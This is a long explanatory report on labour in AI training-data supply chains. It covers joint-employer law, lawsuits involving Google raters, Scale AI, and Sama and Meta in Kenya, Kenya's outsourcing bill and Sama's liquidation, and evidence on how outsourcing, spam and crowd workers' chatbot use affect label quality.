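The German wage guarantee might not apply to the lab. In 2019 the Federal Labour Court refused to make the owner of a Berlin shopping centre pay a building worker whose employer had not paid him. The court read the law as covering companies that subcontract work they have promised to a customer, and the owner had ordered the building for its own use. A parcel company that subcontracts deliveries is covered, but an AI lab that buys labels to train its own model looks more like the owner of the shopping centre. The main vendor would be liable for wages the second vendor owes its workers, because the main vendor had promised the labels to the lab, but the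 lab probably would not be liable.

The worker's location is an even bigger limit on the client's liability. German minimum wage law protects people who work in Germany, and American labour law offers little help to an annotator in Madagascar. Workers outside the client's country usually have to persuade a court in their own country that it can hear a claim against a foreign company, as content moderators in Kenya have tried to do with Meta.

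### Google's raters

The American disputes most like Amazon's involve Google. GlobalLogic, owned by Hitachi of Japan, supplies people who rate and rewrite the answers of Google's AI products. In 2025 more than 200 of them lost their jobs during a conflict over pay and working conditions. Some filed complaints with the labour board, alleging that GlobalLogic had fired them for speaking up.

Raters whom GlobalLogic hired directly reportedly earned $28 to $32 an hour, while those who came through its subcontractors reportedly earned $18 to $22 for much the same work. Raters also complained that they had less and less time for each task. Google replied that the raters worked for GlobalLogic or its subcontractors, that those companies were responsible for their working conditions, and that Google audits its suppliers against a code of conduct.

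Google's answer on pay fits the board's rule fairly well. A client that pays a vendor a fee and lets it set wages does not directly control those wages, even if the fee is too low to allow a raise. A guideline that describes a good answer probably counts as an expectation for the contract. Time limits are harder to classify, but if GlobalLogic chose them, they are weak evidence of Google's control. If Google's own staff had set the pace of each task and corrected individual raters, the raters would have a much better argument that Google supervised them.

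In an earlier case, in 2023, the labour board treated Google as a joint employer of people who worked on YouTube Music in Texas through the outsourcing firm Cognizant. The workers voted 41 to 0 to join a union, but Google refused to bargain, saying that it did not control their terms of employment. The 2023 rule never took effect, so the board made its decision under the narrow 2020 standard that applies now. A technology company can therefore be a joint employer under that standard if it involves itself closely enough in a vendor's work.

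The workers gained little from their victory. Cognizant's contract ended in early 2024, and they lost their jobs before any bargaining took place. A federal appeals court later dismissed the case as moot. Appen's raters lost their work in a similar way after they won their raise. A client that is a joint employer can be forced to negotiate with a subcontractor's workers, but it can still stop buying the subcontractor's services.

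Other labs could run into the same issue unintentionally. OpenAI advertised a staff job calibrating the trainers its vendors supply. Revising a guideline and sending it to the vendor is probably harmless under the rule, but regular sessions in which OpenAI staff tell individual trainers how to judge an answer would look more like supervision. Microsoft's UHRS platform delivers tasks to workers through the client's own system, which raises a question about direction, though giving a pool of people access to tasks may differ from assigning one to a particular person.

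### Employees of nobody

Joint employment means sharing responsibility for another company's employees, but crowdwork platforms usually classify their workers as independent contractors, who have no employer. Many data workers would therefore first have to establish that they are employees, so the first lawsuits over pay have been against the vendors.

A former worker sued Scale AI in a California court in December 2024, alleging that it had misclassified people as contractors and underpaid them. Another suit with similar claims followed a month later. In May 2025 a worker brought a proposed class action against Surge AI, alleging misclassification and unpaid training time. Both companies rejected the accusations. The US Department of Labor had also been investigating whether Scale complied with federal wage law. It dropped the inquiry in May 2025, but that doesn't decide the private suits.

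The choice of California matters because the state's "ABC" test treats a worker as an employee unless the company proves three things: that it does not control the work, that the work lies outside its usual business, and that the worker has an independent trade of the same kind. The second is hard to prove for a company whose business is selling labels. A pharmacist who checks model answers at weekends may well have an independent trade, but the vendor must still prove the other two.

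Federal law is becoming more favorable to vendors. On 19 November 2026 the government announced a final rule that replaces its 2024 regulations with a version close to the one from 2021. The U.S. Department of Labor's *Employee or Independent Contractor Status Under the Fair Labor Standards Act* (2026) explains that the question is whether workers are in business for themselves or depend economically on the company. The rule does not change state law, so it does not affect the ABC test in the California cases.

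Even if the workers win, they may prove only that Scale or Surge employed them. To hold the lab liable as well, they would have to show that it was a joint employer, which requires knowing which lab it was and what it told the vendor to do. Confidentiality keeps many workers from knowing either. Ervin's drivers wore shirts with Amazon's name on them and their employer supported them, but Amazon still refused to hand over documents that the government demanded.

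### Would liability make buyers stop setting standards?

Companies reasonably object that anyone who buys a service cares how well it is done. At the Palmdale trial, Amazon's lawyer asked Ervin whether he expected his own suppliers to live up to their contracts. Ervin said he did, but added, "I wouldn't bully them." Amazon says its contract terms are common in the industry and exist for safety and reliability. Christine Chan, who owns another of Amazon's delivery contractors, compared the relationship to a fast-food franchise and said she ran her own business.

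The objection is stronger for data work than for parcel delivery, because a label is useless to a lab unless the rater followed the lab's idea of a good answer, while a parcel can reach the right address whatever the driver's manner. If detailed guidelines alone made a lab an employer, it could hardly buy labels from anyone. The board's rule already gives buyers considerable protection, since it does not count expectations for a contract as control. It gives less protection to a client that manages individual workers.

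Another worry is that buyers would respond to liability by asking less of their subcontractors. William Cowen, who ran the Palmdale prosecution before Carey took over, gave companies roughly that advice: "stop sticking your nose in another employer's business". He also said other companies had hired their workers directly once the government decided they would be liable anyway. Amazon has threatened to move delivery operations outside New York City if the bill passes.

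These remarks come from people involved in the dispute and don't show which response is most common. Amazon's behaviour offers a little more evidence. It faced possible joint-employer liability from 2024 until the settlement, and drivers were still describing close surveillance and strict rules in 2026. Amazon seems to have preferred fighting the case to giving up control, perhaps because it valued control so highly or because it expected to win.

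A lab would probably keep its quality standards too, because it needs usable labels, but it could more easily give up standards that protect workers. For example, a lab might want to require vendors to pay at least $20 an hour and to let workers stop when a task upsets them. A wage floor may not amount to setting wages, since the vendor can still pay more, but a cautious lawyer could advise the lab to leave pay out of the contract anyway. The lab would then look less like an employer, and the workers would be worse off.

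Chain liability gives a buyer no reason to stay ignorant or avoid setting standards, because it owes the money either way. The certificate defence in the German parcel law even rewards a company for checking on its subcontractor. But the defence can also favour large vendors over small ones that struggle to produce the paperwork, and buyers may demand a deposit from vendors they don't trust.

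## What does outsourced content moderation show about blame when a contract goes wrong?

Courts in Kenya have gone further than the American labour board in letting workers pursue the company at the top of an outsourcing chain. The workers were content moderators, who decide whether what people upload breaks a platform's rules. In 2022, the first of them sued both Meta, which owns Facebook and wrote the rules, and Sama, the outsourcing firm that employed him. His case was still unresolved in the spring of 2026, and by November Sama was going into liquidation.

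Content moderation is the closest precedent for AI data work because parts of the two jobs are nearly the same. A moderator checks a video against Facebook's rule on violence, much as a safety labeller checks a prompt against an AI company's. The companies also overlap. Sama, working from Nairobi, moderated Facebook content for Meta, labelled disturbing text for OpenAI and later helped train the AI in Meta's smart glasses.

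Content moderation differs from data work mainly in that a moderator's decision affects one post immediately, whereas a label affects a model later and indirectly. Outsiders can spot a bad moderation decision much more easily than a bad label, so accountability should be easier to achieve for moderation.

### Who tells a moderator what to do

Sarah Roberts, an American information scholar, interviewed moderators for *Behind the Screen* (2019). Some of them worked in the offices of a large Silicon Valley platform but had contracts with an outside firm. They applied detailed rules that the platform's own policy staff wrote and kept secret. Under those rules, graphic footage of the war in Syria stayed up while footage of drug killings in Mexico came down. The moderators could see the inconsistency but had no power to change the rules.

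In India, Sana Ahmad and Martin Krzywdzinski (2022) found much the same division of labour at a greater distance. The platforms supplied the rules and software, and the vendors supplied the staff and pushed them to meet speed and accuracy targets.

*How AI's Labor Supply Chains Fail Workers* (Arends, 2026) includes a more recent account from a worker at Sama's Nairobi office. "Grace", whose name Arends changed, worked nights on Meta's AI products until April 2026. She said Sama's software recorded her attendance, while Meta's system tracked everything from bathroom breaks to daily productivity. This is one person's account, and neither company replied to Arends's questions. If it is right, Meta monitored Grace more closely than many employers monitor their own staff, and under American law such monitoring might help to show joint employment.

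When content moderation is outsourced, the vendor can answer for wages, contracts and counselling, but it can't explain why one kind of video stays up or why the queue is so long. The client can explain both, but says the workers are someone else's employees.

### Sama's promise

Sama was supposed to be better than other outsourcing firms. Leila Janah founded it in 2008 as a non-profit called Samasource. Through what she called impact sourcing, it would give outsourced digital work to people who struggled to find formal jobs, so that ordinary business spending would reduce poverty. Sama later became a for-profit company but still promised living wages. In a statement about job cuts in its American offices, Sama said it had lifted more than 60,000 people out of poverty.

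In April and May 2023, researchers from the Fairwork project visited three of Sama's centres in Kenya and Uganda. They interviewed workers and managers, watched the production floors and read company documents. In *The poverty of ethical AI*, Muldoon, Cant and colleagues (2023) report low wages, insecure contracts, strict discipline and sexual harassment. They also say that Sama used its ethical reputation to attract clients and investors while conditions at the centres remained poor.

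Sama made many changes after the researchers presented their preliminary results, so these findings describe the company before those changes. For a while, Fairwork was perhaps the closest thing Sama's workers had to a forum in Bovens's sense.

But Fairwork was questioning the vendor, and Muldoon and colleagues doubt that a vendor can do much alone. Clients can move this work to another continent for a small saving. An Accenture survey they cite found that outsourcing clients cared most about cost and quality and put social goals second. A vendor that offers longer contracts and higher wages has to charge more or earn less. The researchers conclude that lasting improvement needs pressure from clients, organised workers or the law.

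### The OpenAI contract

Billy Perrigo reported in TIME in January 2023 that OpenAI had hired Sama in late 2021 to label passages describing violence, sexual abuse and hate speech. OpenAI wanted the labels to train a filter that would keep such material out of ChatGPT. The contracts set a rate of $12.50 an hour, and the labellers took home about $1.32 to $2 an hour. Sama replied that labellers could earn $1.46 to $3.74 an hour after tax, and that the $12.50 also covered premises, benefits, quality analysts and team leaders.

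By TIME's figures, the labellers took home only 11% to 16% of what OpenAI paid Sama, but the rest was not all profit. TechCabal's *Kenya proposes new law to hold outsourcing firms liable for employee claims* compares the $2 wage directly with the $12 fee, although the fee also had to pay for a whole office. Mercor passes on about two-thirds of its revenue to its contractors, but they work from home and it has no production floor to run. Only Sama's accounts for the project could show how much it kept.

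OpenAI told TIME that Sama was responsible for the labellers' pay and mental health support. The two companies disagreed about a second project, in which Sama collected sexual and violent images for OpenAI. Sama said OpenAI added some categories of illegal images to its instructions after the work began. OpenAI said it had never wanted such images and that there had been a miscommunication. Sama ended the labelling contract in February 2022, eight months early. None of the labellers had written the instructions, but most moved to lower-paid work and others lost their jobs.

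### Facebook's moderators go to court

Sama had meanwhile been running Facebook's first moderation centre in sub-Saharan Africa. Daniel Motaung, a South African who had worked there, told his story to TIME in February 2022. Sama published a reply, listed by BHRRC, titled "What TIME got wrong". In May, Motaung sued Sama and Meta in Kenya's employment court. He alleged human trafficking, irregular pay, union busting and inadequate mental health support, and asked for the kind of support Facebook offers staff in other countries.

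Meta replied that it was incorporated in the United States and Ireland and that a Kenyan court had no authority over it. A month after the suit began, lawyers for both companies asked the court to stop Motaung from talking to the press, arguing that he might prejudice the case.

The moderation centre closed early in 2023, but accounts differ about who made the decision. Nothias's *Jurisdiction over Meta Inc. in Kenyan Courts* attributes it to Meta, while Njanja's *Meta content review partner Sama told by court to pay moderator* (2023) describes Sama as winding down its own moderation business. More than 200 people lost their jobs, and many of the moderators were foreigners who also lost their work permits.

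In March, 184 of the moderators sued over their dismissal. They said they had lost their jobs for organising a union, and that Majorel, the Luxembourg firm that took over the moderation, had refused on Meta's instructions to hire them. Meta again argued that it did not employ them and was not based in Kenya.

The two cases then produced a long series of decisions, mostly about whether Meta had to take part at all.

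| Date | Decision |
|---|---|
| February 2023 | The employment court refuses to remove Meta from Motaung's case |
| April 2023 | The court accepts jurisdiction over the mass dismissal and keeps the dismissals on hold |
| May 2023 | The court orders Sama to pay April salaries it had withheld from some moderators |
| June 2023 | Interim orders require Sama to keep paying and Meta to provide medical and psychiatric care |
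| December 2023 | The court refuses to hold Meta in contempt |
| January 2024 | Motaung gets permission to serve court papers on Meta abroad |
| September 2024 | The Court of Appeal rejects Meta's appeals, so both cases can go to trial |
| February 2026 | The employment court postpones rulings in both cases |

Before any trial, one judge described Meta as the moderators' "true employer", partly because they reviewed posts in Facebook's own software. The Court of Appeal's decision is firmer but narrower. It allows a Kenyan court to hear the claims but does not decide whether Meta did anything wrong.

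In Motaung's case, the judge accepted that Meta offers its products to the public in Kenya and earns advertising revenue there, so it did not need an office in Nairobi to fall under the court's jurisdiction. An AI lab that sells a chatbot to Kenyans and buys labels from a Nairobi vendor seems to be in a similar position. The argument would be weaker against a lab that buys labels in a country where it has hardly any customers.

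Winning on jurisdiction brought the moderators little immediate help. In August 2023, Meta agreed to mediation under a former chief justice, with 21 days to settle. By then the moderators had gone four months without pay, according to *Back to court* (2023) by Foxglove, a British campaign group that supports them. The talks collapsed in October. The moderators' lawyer, Mercy Mutemi, accused the companies of stalling by repeatedly asking for extensions.

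Meta was entitled to contest jurisdiction, and courts sometimes accept such objections. But Meta could afford to argue about procedure for years, and the delay was much harder on a dismissed moderator who had no work permit and had to pay rent in a foreign city.

### Blame for the rules

A third Kenyan case concerns the people moderation is supposed to protect. In December 2022, two Ethiopians and a Kenyan rights group sued Meta over posts that spread during the war in Ethiopia's Tigray region. The father of one of the Ethiopians, chemistry professor Meareg Amare, was shot dead outside his home after Facebook posts identified him as Tigrayan and called for action against him. The petitioners want Facebook to hire enough moderators who know the local languages and to set up a compensation fund for victims.

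The case is mainly about Meta's decisions. Gathimba (2026) writes in *Meta Returns to Kenya’s High Court Over Hate Speech in Ethiopia* that Facebook preferred "soft actions" to removing inflammatory posts, because removals would have lowered its measure of user interaction. If that is correct, a moderator in Nairobi could have followed every instruction and still left a dangerous post online. Retraining the moderator or fining Sama would not have changed those instructions.

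Outsourcing unexpectedly helped the petitioners. The High Court ruled in April 2025 that it could hear the case because Facebook had been running a moderation centre in Nairobi when they filed it. Sama employed the staff, but the court treated the centre as part of Facebook's operations. The work there stopped three months after the filing. If the petitioners had sued after it stopped, they would have needed another argument for bringing the case in Kenya.

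### The work moves, and then it ends

After Majorel took over the moderation, the work eventually moved from Kenya to Ghana, according to a media investigation cited in SOMO's *Kenya*, an article about technology companies' lobbying. Mutemi told SOMO that other governments were now scared because they had seen what happened when Kenyans tried to hold Meta to account.

The threat of leaving is real, but it does not explain everything Meta did. Meta kept buying data work from Sama in Nairobi for three years after the moderation centre closed, while both lawsuits were in progress. If it had only been trying to avoid Kenyan courts, it would have had little reason to keep more than a thousand people working on its AI products there.

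That arrangement ended in 2026. In February the Swedish newspaper Svenska Dagbladet reported that Meta's smart glasses were capturing intimate footage of people, with little transparency about what happened to the footage. Grace remembers that Meta emptied the workers' queues around midnight on the day the story appeared, and that managers began looking for whoever had talked to the journalists. On 16 April Sama announced 1,108 redundancies. Capital FM's *Sama to lay off 1,108 Nairobi staff after Meta contract exit* (2026) reports that Meta had formally ended a large contract and that Sama had tried and failed to save it.

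Grace and several colleagues believe they lost their jobs because of the newspaper story. The timing and what they say managers told them support this but don't prove it, because Meta could also have had commercial reasons.

Meta said of the job losses that Sama was the employer. Sama said that it was following the redundancy section of Kenya's Employment Act and that client programmes change "as is standard in our industry". Both statements may well be accurate, but together they leave nobody to explain why the work stopped. If workers had told reporters about a privacy problem, they had done the public a service, and few others seem likely to do the same after watching a thousand colleagues lose their jobs.

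Grace had been at Sama for more than ten years and earned 30,000 shillings (about $230) a month before tax. With 22 eight-hour shifts a month, that is roughly $1.30 an hour, close to the lowest take-home pay that TIME reported for the OpenAI project. Workers on that wage will have saved little for when they need to look for another job. Sama offered them counselling, but Grace distrusted the counsellors because she saw them having lunch with top managers.

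### What liquidation leaves for the workers

News that Sama was closing came on 9 November 2026. Perrigo (2026) reported in *Former Meta and OpenAI Contractor Sama Liquidates, Citing Lawsuits* that a letter to the company's creditors blamed lawsuits.

In a liquidation, a liquidator takes over the company, sells its assets and pays its creditors in an order set by law. When the money runs out, the remaining creditors get nothing. The company then ceases to exist, so nobody can collect the unpaid debts later.

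In a Kenyan liquidation, the costs of the process itself are among the first to be paid, according to Chambers' *Insolvency 2025* (2025), a guide for lawyers. Employees' wages for the four months before the liquidation began come next, including holiday pay and redundancy compensation. This priority would help the staff who lost their jobs in 2026 if Sama still owes them redundancy pay. It would probably help Motaung and the other moderators much less, because damages for trauma or for a dismissal in 2023 are not recent wages. Those claims would most likely rank with ordinary suppliers' unpaid bills.

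In 2026 another 30 former moderators sued over their work for Meta and Sama, seeking 3.6 billion shillings, or about $28 million (Muthoni, *30 ex-Meta moderators sue for Sh3.6bn over trauma, exploitation claims*). If they won all of it and the liquidator had 360 million shillings left for ordinary creditors, they would receive at most a tenth of their award. The 360 million is an invented figure, and the real one could be zero.

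Which company is in liquidation also matters. Motaung sued a Kenyan subsidiary, Samasource Kenya EPZ Limited, but the group is based in San Francisco. If only the American parent is in liquidation, American law decides who gets paid from its assets, and the Kenyan subsidiary may still owe its own debts.

Either way, Meta's liability matters far more to the moderators now than it did in 2022. They had two companies to sue then, and Meta was the harder one to reach, but it may soon be the only one able to pay. In November, the Oversight Lab, the Nairobi organisation that Mutemi runs, renewed its demand for compensation. *Meta Faces Fresh Pressure Over Content Moderators' Mental Health* (Ngugi, 2026) reports the Lab's complaint that outsourcing leaves workers chasing a contractor while the company that benefits stays out of reach.

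### Kenya's bill to protect clients

Others may bring cases like the moderators', but a bill in the Kenyan parliament could make that harder. The bill appeared in November 2024, two months after the Court of Appeal ruled against Meta.

The *Business Laws (Amendment) Bill, 2024* (Parliament of Kenya, 2024) would make an outsourcing firm "responsible for any claim raised by an employee" about their contract. The firm could not defend itself by arguing that another company had benefited from the work. This appears to be good for workers, and TechCabal reported it as a plan to hold outsourcing firms liable. The bill would also count people who do outsourced work from home as employees, which could help many of them.

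SOMO reads the same clause as protecting clients, so that workers could sue Sama but not Meta, though nothing in the bill's employment clauses declares a client immune. The bill defines an employer as whoever signed the contract of service, and it requires the outsourcing firm to provide the worker's tools even if a client owns them. The requirement about tools seems to weaken the reasoning of the judge who called Meta the true employer partly because the moderators used its software. A client could argue that under the new law the use of its software does not show that it is the employer, because the vendor is responsible for supplying the tools. A court might still disagree, so the clause is better described as a strong defence than as complete immunity.

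In December 2024, President William Ruto told Sama's representatives at a public meeting that "we have changed the law" and that nobody would take them to court again. But the bill had not yet had its first reading in the Senate, and it would make Sama answer for more claims.

The outsourcing clause is in Senate Bill No. 51, which passed its third reading in the Senate on 7 August 2025 and then went to the National Assembly. Some of the confusion about whether the proposal is a bill or a law probably comes from its name. Ruto signed a different Business Laws (Amendment) Bill into law on 11 December 2024, but it deals with banking, product standards and special economic zones, as EY's *Kenya enacts Business Laws (Amendment) Act, 2024* (2025) explains.

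*Accordi poco trasparenti tra Nairobi e le big tech* (Otieno, Chukunzira and Saba, 2026) says that parliament approved the proposed changes in August 2026, but this may refer to the Senate's vote a year earlier. In November 2026, the page *The Business Laws (Amendment) Bill, 2024* on Mzalendo, a Kenyan site that tracks legislation, still listed the August 2025 reading as the latest stage and showed no presidential assent. On that evidence, the proposal is still a bill.

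The bill's sponsor, Senate majority leader Aaron Cheruiyot, says that outsourcing companies asked for the change and that the industry could one day employ millions of Kenyans. Meta denies lobbying for it, and may not have needed to, since Ruto said that Sama had been about to move most of its operations to Uganda. Tech workers have challenged the bill in the High Court, arguing that the Senate passed it without consulting the public.

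By contrast, a separate 2025 proposal would allow people to sue foreign companies in Kenya even if the companies have never registered there (Lawi, 2025). If both proposals became law, a Kenyan worker could bring Meta to court more easily but might have a weaker case.

Sama's liquidation makes Senate Bill No. 51 look worse for workers than it did in 2024, because a future group of moderators could win their case under the new law after the one company that clearly owed them compensation had ceased to exist.

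### Did the lawsuits destroy a good employer?

Sama's letter to its creditors suggests instead that campaigners and journalists destroyed formal jobs for poor people by going after the firm that provided them, and that less scrupulous vendors in other countries will get the work.

This argument has some merit. Sama offered employment contracts and offices, which crowdwork platforms don't, and it changed some of its practices when Fairwork criticised them. In a randomised trial by MIT researchers, people with access to Sama's training and jobs went on to have higher employment and earnings, according to the company announcement in Distill Intelligence's *Latest Sama News & Updates*. If the alternative was no formal job, a badly paid one at Sama could still be an improvement.

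The trial can't show that Sama treated its moderators well, though. Trainees could gain on average even if the minority who spent their days watching violent videos were seriously harmed. The trial also doesn't show that Sama's pay was as high as its clients could afford. Someone can be better off with a job than without one and still have a valid claim against the employer.

The timing also makes the lawsuits less likely to be the main cause of Sama's liquidation. Motaung sued in May 2022 and the 184 moderators in March 2023. Sama stayed in business for years after both suits were filed and kept a contract that supported more than a thousand jobs. It went into liquidation less than seven months after that contract ended. WeeTracker's *How Losing One Client Suddenly Collapsed 1000+ Jobs In Kenya’s AI Hub* blames dependence on a single client, together with automation and shrinking margins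 across the industry.

If Grace is right about why Meta left, publicity is a more plausible cause than litigation. But the Swedish newspaper was reporting on Meta's glasses and the privacy of the people they filmed. Sama did not design the glasses or decide what they recorded. Its workers lost their jobs over a scandal about a client's product, so it is strange to blame workers' rights campaigners for the job losses.

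Legal bills could still have put Sama out of business after it had just lost its biggest source of income, and unresolved claims may have deterred investors or new clients. Sama's accounts would help settle this by showing how much it spent on the lawsuits and how much revenue it lost with Meta. Until someone publishes them, the lost contract is the better-supported explanation, and the letter comes from a company with an obvious interest in blaming the people who sued it.

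Lawsuits and bad publicity harm a vendor far more than they harm a client that can take its work elsewhere, and a vendor that has publicly promised fair treatment is an easier target than an unknown one. Campaigners who can reach only the vendor may therefore drive out the firms that were at least willing to be inspected. Motaung and his colleagues saw this danger early and named Meta in their first suit, although suing Sama alone would have been much simpler.

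## Does layered outsourcing make training data worse?

Even an AI company that feels no duty towards a vendor's workers has a selfish reason to care how the vendor treats them, because bad treatment may lead to bad labels. No published study appears to have tested whether each extra company in the chain makes the labels worse. There is decent evidence about several ways data go bad, but most of them can happen with a single vendor.

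Much of the detail comes from two studies of workers. Chandhiramowuli, Taylor and colleagues (2023) studied two offices in smaller Indian cities and towns for *Making Data Work Count*. A company they call Data Futures won projects from AI developers through its Bangalore headquarters and passed them to these offices. One researcher spent 160 hours there between June and August 2022, often sitting beside annotators as they worked, and spoke to 30 annotators, 8 team leaders and 7 managers.

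For the American study, *Ghost Workers in the AI Machine*, the Alphabet Workers Union (AWU-CWA) and the advocacy group TechEquity surveyed 160 data workers between April and July 2025 and interviewed 15 of them. They recruited people through social media and worker networks, so workers with complaints were probably more likely to answer. The percentages are best read as describing only those 160 people.

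### Less time and less pay

In the Indian offices, managers and clients negotiated the pace of work. Annotators tried a new kind of task for about an hour, and their manager proposed their average output as the hourly target. Clients often wanted more. In one mapping project, the team thought 50 tasks an hour was realistic, but the client expected 60 to 70, which would have cut the time per task from 72 seconds to between 51 and 60. An hour's trial also does not measure the fatigue of doing the same task all day for weeks. Managers hoped to win more work from the same client, which gave them a reason not to argue too hard.

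In the US survey, 69% of workers had to meet an average estimated time for each task, and more than half of those said it was often too short to do the task accurately. A TELUS worker described getting five minutes to check a video that might last three hours. Someone who took ten minutes to be more careful would be paid for five, or effectively $7 an hour at the $14 rate other TELUS workers reported.

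Competition for contracts can tighten these time limits. Digitive supplies raters to GlobalLogic, which supplies them to Google. One Digitive worker recalled the head of Google's rating projects telling a meeting, "You better get your times down or you won't have a job". He explained that they had not yet won the project.

The evidence that low pay itself makes labels less accurate is weaker. GlobalLogic's subcontracted raters reportedly earned less than its direct employees, but nobody has published accuracy figures for the two groups.

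### Instructions going down, questions going up

American workers often complained about their instructions. One fact-checker described three or four revisions arriving back to back, and guessed that bad instructions caused 75% of poor or unusable work. A GlobalLogic worker had to reach 97% accuracy using documents that did not cover many of the answers to be rated. Only 14% of respondents found the requirements for staying in good standing completely clear.

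AWU-CWA and TechEquity also report that 87% of workers "regularly" get tasks for which they lack adequate training, but that figure seems to include everyone who did not answer "never". A more informative figure is the 46% who said this happened at least several times a week.

These complaints rarely show which company was at fault. A vendor may have distorted a good guideline, or the lab may have written a bad one. In one case, Google itself made the change. It used to encourage raters to skip specialised answers that they lacked the expertise to judge, but in late 2024 it told them to rate the parts they understood. A rater employed directly by Google would have received the same instruction.

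Vendors can also be careless with guidelines. According to TechRepublic's *Scale AI Leaks Meta, Google, xAI Confidential Files*, Business Insider found that Scale AI ran projects for Meta, Google and xAI from public Google Docs. Anyone with the link could open the documents and edit some of them. If a stranger can change a guideline, it is hard to be confident that every worker follows the client's version.

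In the Indian study, annotators who could not tell whether a shopper was picking up an apple or putting it back would tilt their screens towards a neighbour and ask. Once, three or four of them worked together on a single shopping trip, each tracking a different child on screen to see what had ended up in the family's cart. Freelancers working alone at home have nobody to ask in this way.

Little of this discussion reached the client. Managers handled contact with clients, and the daily report mainly listed the number of tasks received, finished and remaining. A three-hour software breakdown took up one line in the report. In another project, an annotator and her colleagues could not tell whether a product was a film or a video game. One of them advised her to skip it, because they would be lectured if their accuracy dropped. As a result, the client did not get the label or learn that its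 product descriptions were confusing.

Fewer questions probably get through a longer chain, just as fewer requirements do, though nobody seems to have counted them.

### When a quality score measures agreement

Data scientists distinguish accuracy from consistency. *The Principles of Data-Centric AI* (Jarrahi, Memariani and Guha, 2022) defines accuracy as how well labels match a "gold standard" of answers trusted to be right. Consistency means that different annotators follow the same procedure. It is much cheaper to measure, because it only requires several people to label the same item.

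In the Indian offices, whenever a quality checker changed an answer, the original counted as an error by the annotator. The "accuracy rate" therefore measured agreement with the checker, and it fed into each worker's performance score.

Review works well when the reviewer knows more than the annotator. A business expert who used to work on Outlier, a platform owned by Scale AI, described having answers marked down by a reviewer without that expertise. Managers advised the worker to raise their average by submitting more good work, since handling an appeal properly would take too much labour.

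Suppose five French-speaking raters review the question about a rent of "six cent septante euros", and only one notices that the tenant is probably Belgian. If the score rewards agreement with the majority, the four who missed the clue get full marks and the one who noticed it looks careless. Raters who depend on that score for more work will soon stop raising such points.

Jarrahi and colleagues recommend using disagreement between annotators to find borderline cases and clarify the guidelines. A lab can do that only if it receives each annotator's answer, but a vendor that wants to look reliable may prefer to send a single answer with a high agreement score.

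### Sold accounts and spam

Individual data workers can pass their accounts to other people without the platform's knowledge, much as clothing factories sometimes pass orders to workshops the buyer has never heard of. For AlgorithmWatch's *Scams and Shadow Workers*, two reporters went undercover in Facebook and WhatsApp groups where people trade accounts on Outlier and similar platforms. Accounts registered in Europe or North America are valuable because they pay more. Someone in Kenya can work on one through a residential proxy, which makes their connection appear to come from a home in another country, and split the earnings with the owner.

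One man offered to open an account with a reporter's Spanish phone number and identity papers, and said he got ten such accounts ready for work each day. Another said 40 of his accounts had been blocked. The reporters also paid $100 for an account that never arrived, so these sellers' claims deserve some suspicion. The investigation shows that the market exists, but not how much of Outlier's work passes through it. Outlier told the reporters that it verifies every contributor's identity and deactivates accounts when necessary.

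Workers on shared accounts can still produce good labels. One Kenyan worker told the reporters that poor work gets accounts suspended, which gives the hidden worker a reason to do well. The harm depends on what the lab wanted. A mathematician in Nairobi can solve equations as well as one in Toronto, but if the lab wanted to know how Canadians would word a complaint to a landlord, the data are wrong even if the worker is excellent.

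The best-known allegation of large-scale spam concerns Scale AI's work for Google. In June 2025, Inc. magazine reported on internal documents about "Bulba Experts", a programme that was supposed to use specialists to train Google's AI. Landymore recounts in *The AI Company Zuckerberg Just Poured $14 Billion Into* that contributors flooded the programme with gibberish, false information and chatbot text between March 2023 and April 2024. Former contractors said that nobody verified degrees, many spammers still got paid, and some who were caught came back using a VPN. One recalled Scale assigning 800 spammers to a single team.

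Scale said that the story was full of inaccuracies and that its safeguards removed spam "before anything goes to customers". The documents strongly suggest that Scale had a serious problem with the work people submitted. They don't show how much of the bad work reached Google, and Landymore doesn't give a figure for its share of the total. Fast recruitment with little vetting was enough to cause the problem without a second vendor, since Scale recruited these contributors through its own platforms, Remotasks and Outlier.

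Supervisors were told to look for chatbot text with a detector called ZeroGPT. Such tools were not very good at the time. In 2023, researchers tested a different product, GPTZero, on ten summaries written by ChatGPT, and it detected six.

### How often do workers use chatbots?

*Artificial Artificial Artificial Intelligence* (Veselovsky, Horta Ribeiro and West, June 2023) is an early measurement of chatbot use by crowd workers. The researchers paid people on Mechanical Turk $1 to summarise a medical abstract. They trained a classifier to tell human summaries from ChatGPT's and checked its results against records of what people had typed and pasted. The classifier labelled between 33% and 46% of the 46 summaries as chatbot-written, depending on the confidence threshold.

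A month later, Veselovsky, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues (2023), in *Prevalence and prevention of large language model use in crowd work*, estimated that about a third of workers used chatbots for the same task on Prolific, a platform that mostly serves researchers. In a follow-up with 720 people, they asked some participants not to use a chatbot and showed them the abstract as an image, which made it harder to copy. Estimated chatbot use fell from 28% to 16%. The chatbot summaries kept more of the essential terms than the human ones but were much more similar to one another.

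Later estimates vary enormously.

| When | Platform | Task | Estimated chatbot use |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 2023 | Mechanical Turk | Summarise a medical abstract | 33–46% of 46 summaries |
| July 2023 | Prolific | Summarise a medical abstract | About a third of 168 workers |
| July–August 2025 | Prolific | Five-minute survey about drones | 8% of 50 people |
| July–August 2025 | Mechanical Turk | The same survey | 84% of 49 people |
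| December 2022 to February 2026 | Prolific | Everything 408 ChatGPT users submitted | 1% of 712,930 submissions |

The drone survey comes from Xu and Malkin (2026), in *A Penny for Your Prompts*. They flagged participants who repeatedly pasted in outside text or admitted to using AI. This method may misclassify some people, but the gap between 8% and 84% is far too large for such errors to explain. On Mechanical Turk, 41% of participants also had closely related internet addresses, which suggests that some were working together or were the same person.

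The last row is the best evidence so far, because it does not rely on guessing AI use from the text. Sehgal, Tonneau and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Assisted Submissions in Online Research Are Rare and Highly Concentrated*, matched workers' donated ChatGPT histories to their Prolific records. Although 68% of these workers had used ChatGPT on a study at least once, it contributed to only 1% of submissions, and 21 people accounted for 64% of those. The true rate could be higher, because most of the workers also used other chatbots, whose histories the researchers did not have. It could also be lower on Prolific as a whole, because everyone in the sample used ChatGPT at least weekly.

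Chatbot use could be 1% overall and still reach a third on one task, such as summarising medical abstracts, which is tedious work that a chatbot can do easily. Much of the work that AI labs now buy involves writing and reasoning, so the 2023 figures may be a better guide to it than Prolific's average. Nobody has published a comparable measurement for Scale, Surge or Mercor.

AI assistance can also affect preference labels. In the study by Sehgal and colleagues, about half of the assisted submissions involved choices, ratings or exact answers, and 55% involved something subjective, such as an attitude or a preference. If workers ask ChatGPT which answer to prefer, a lab that pays for human preferences gets ChatGPT's instead.

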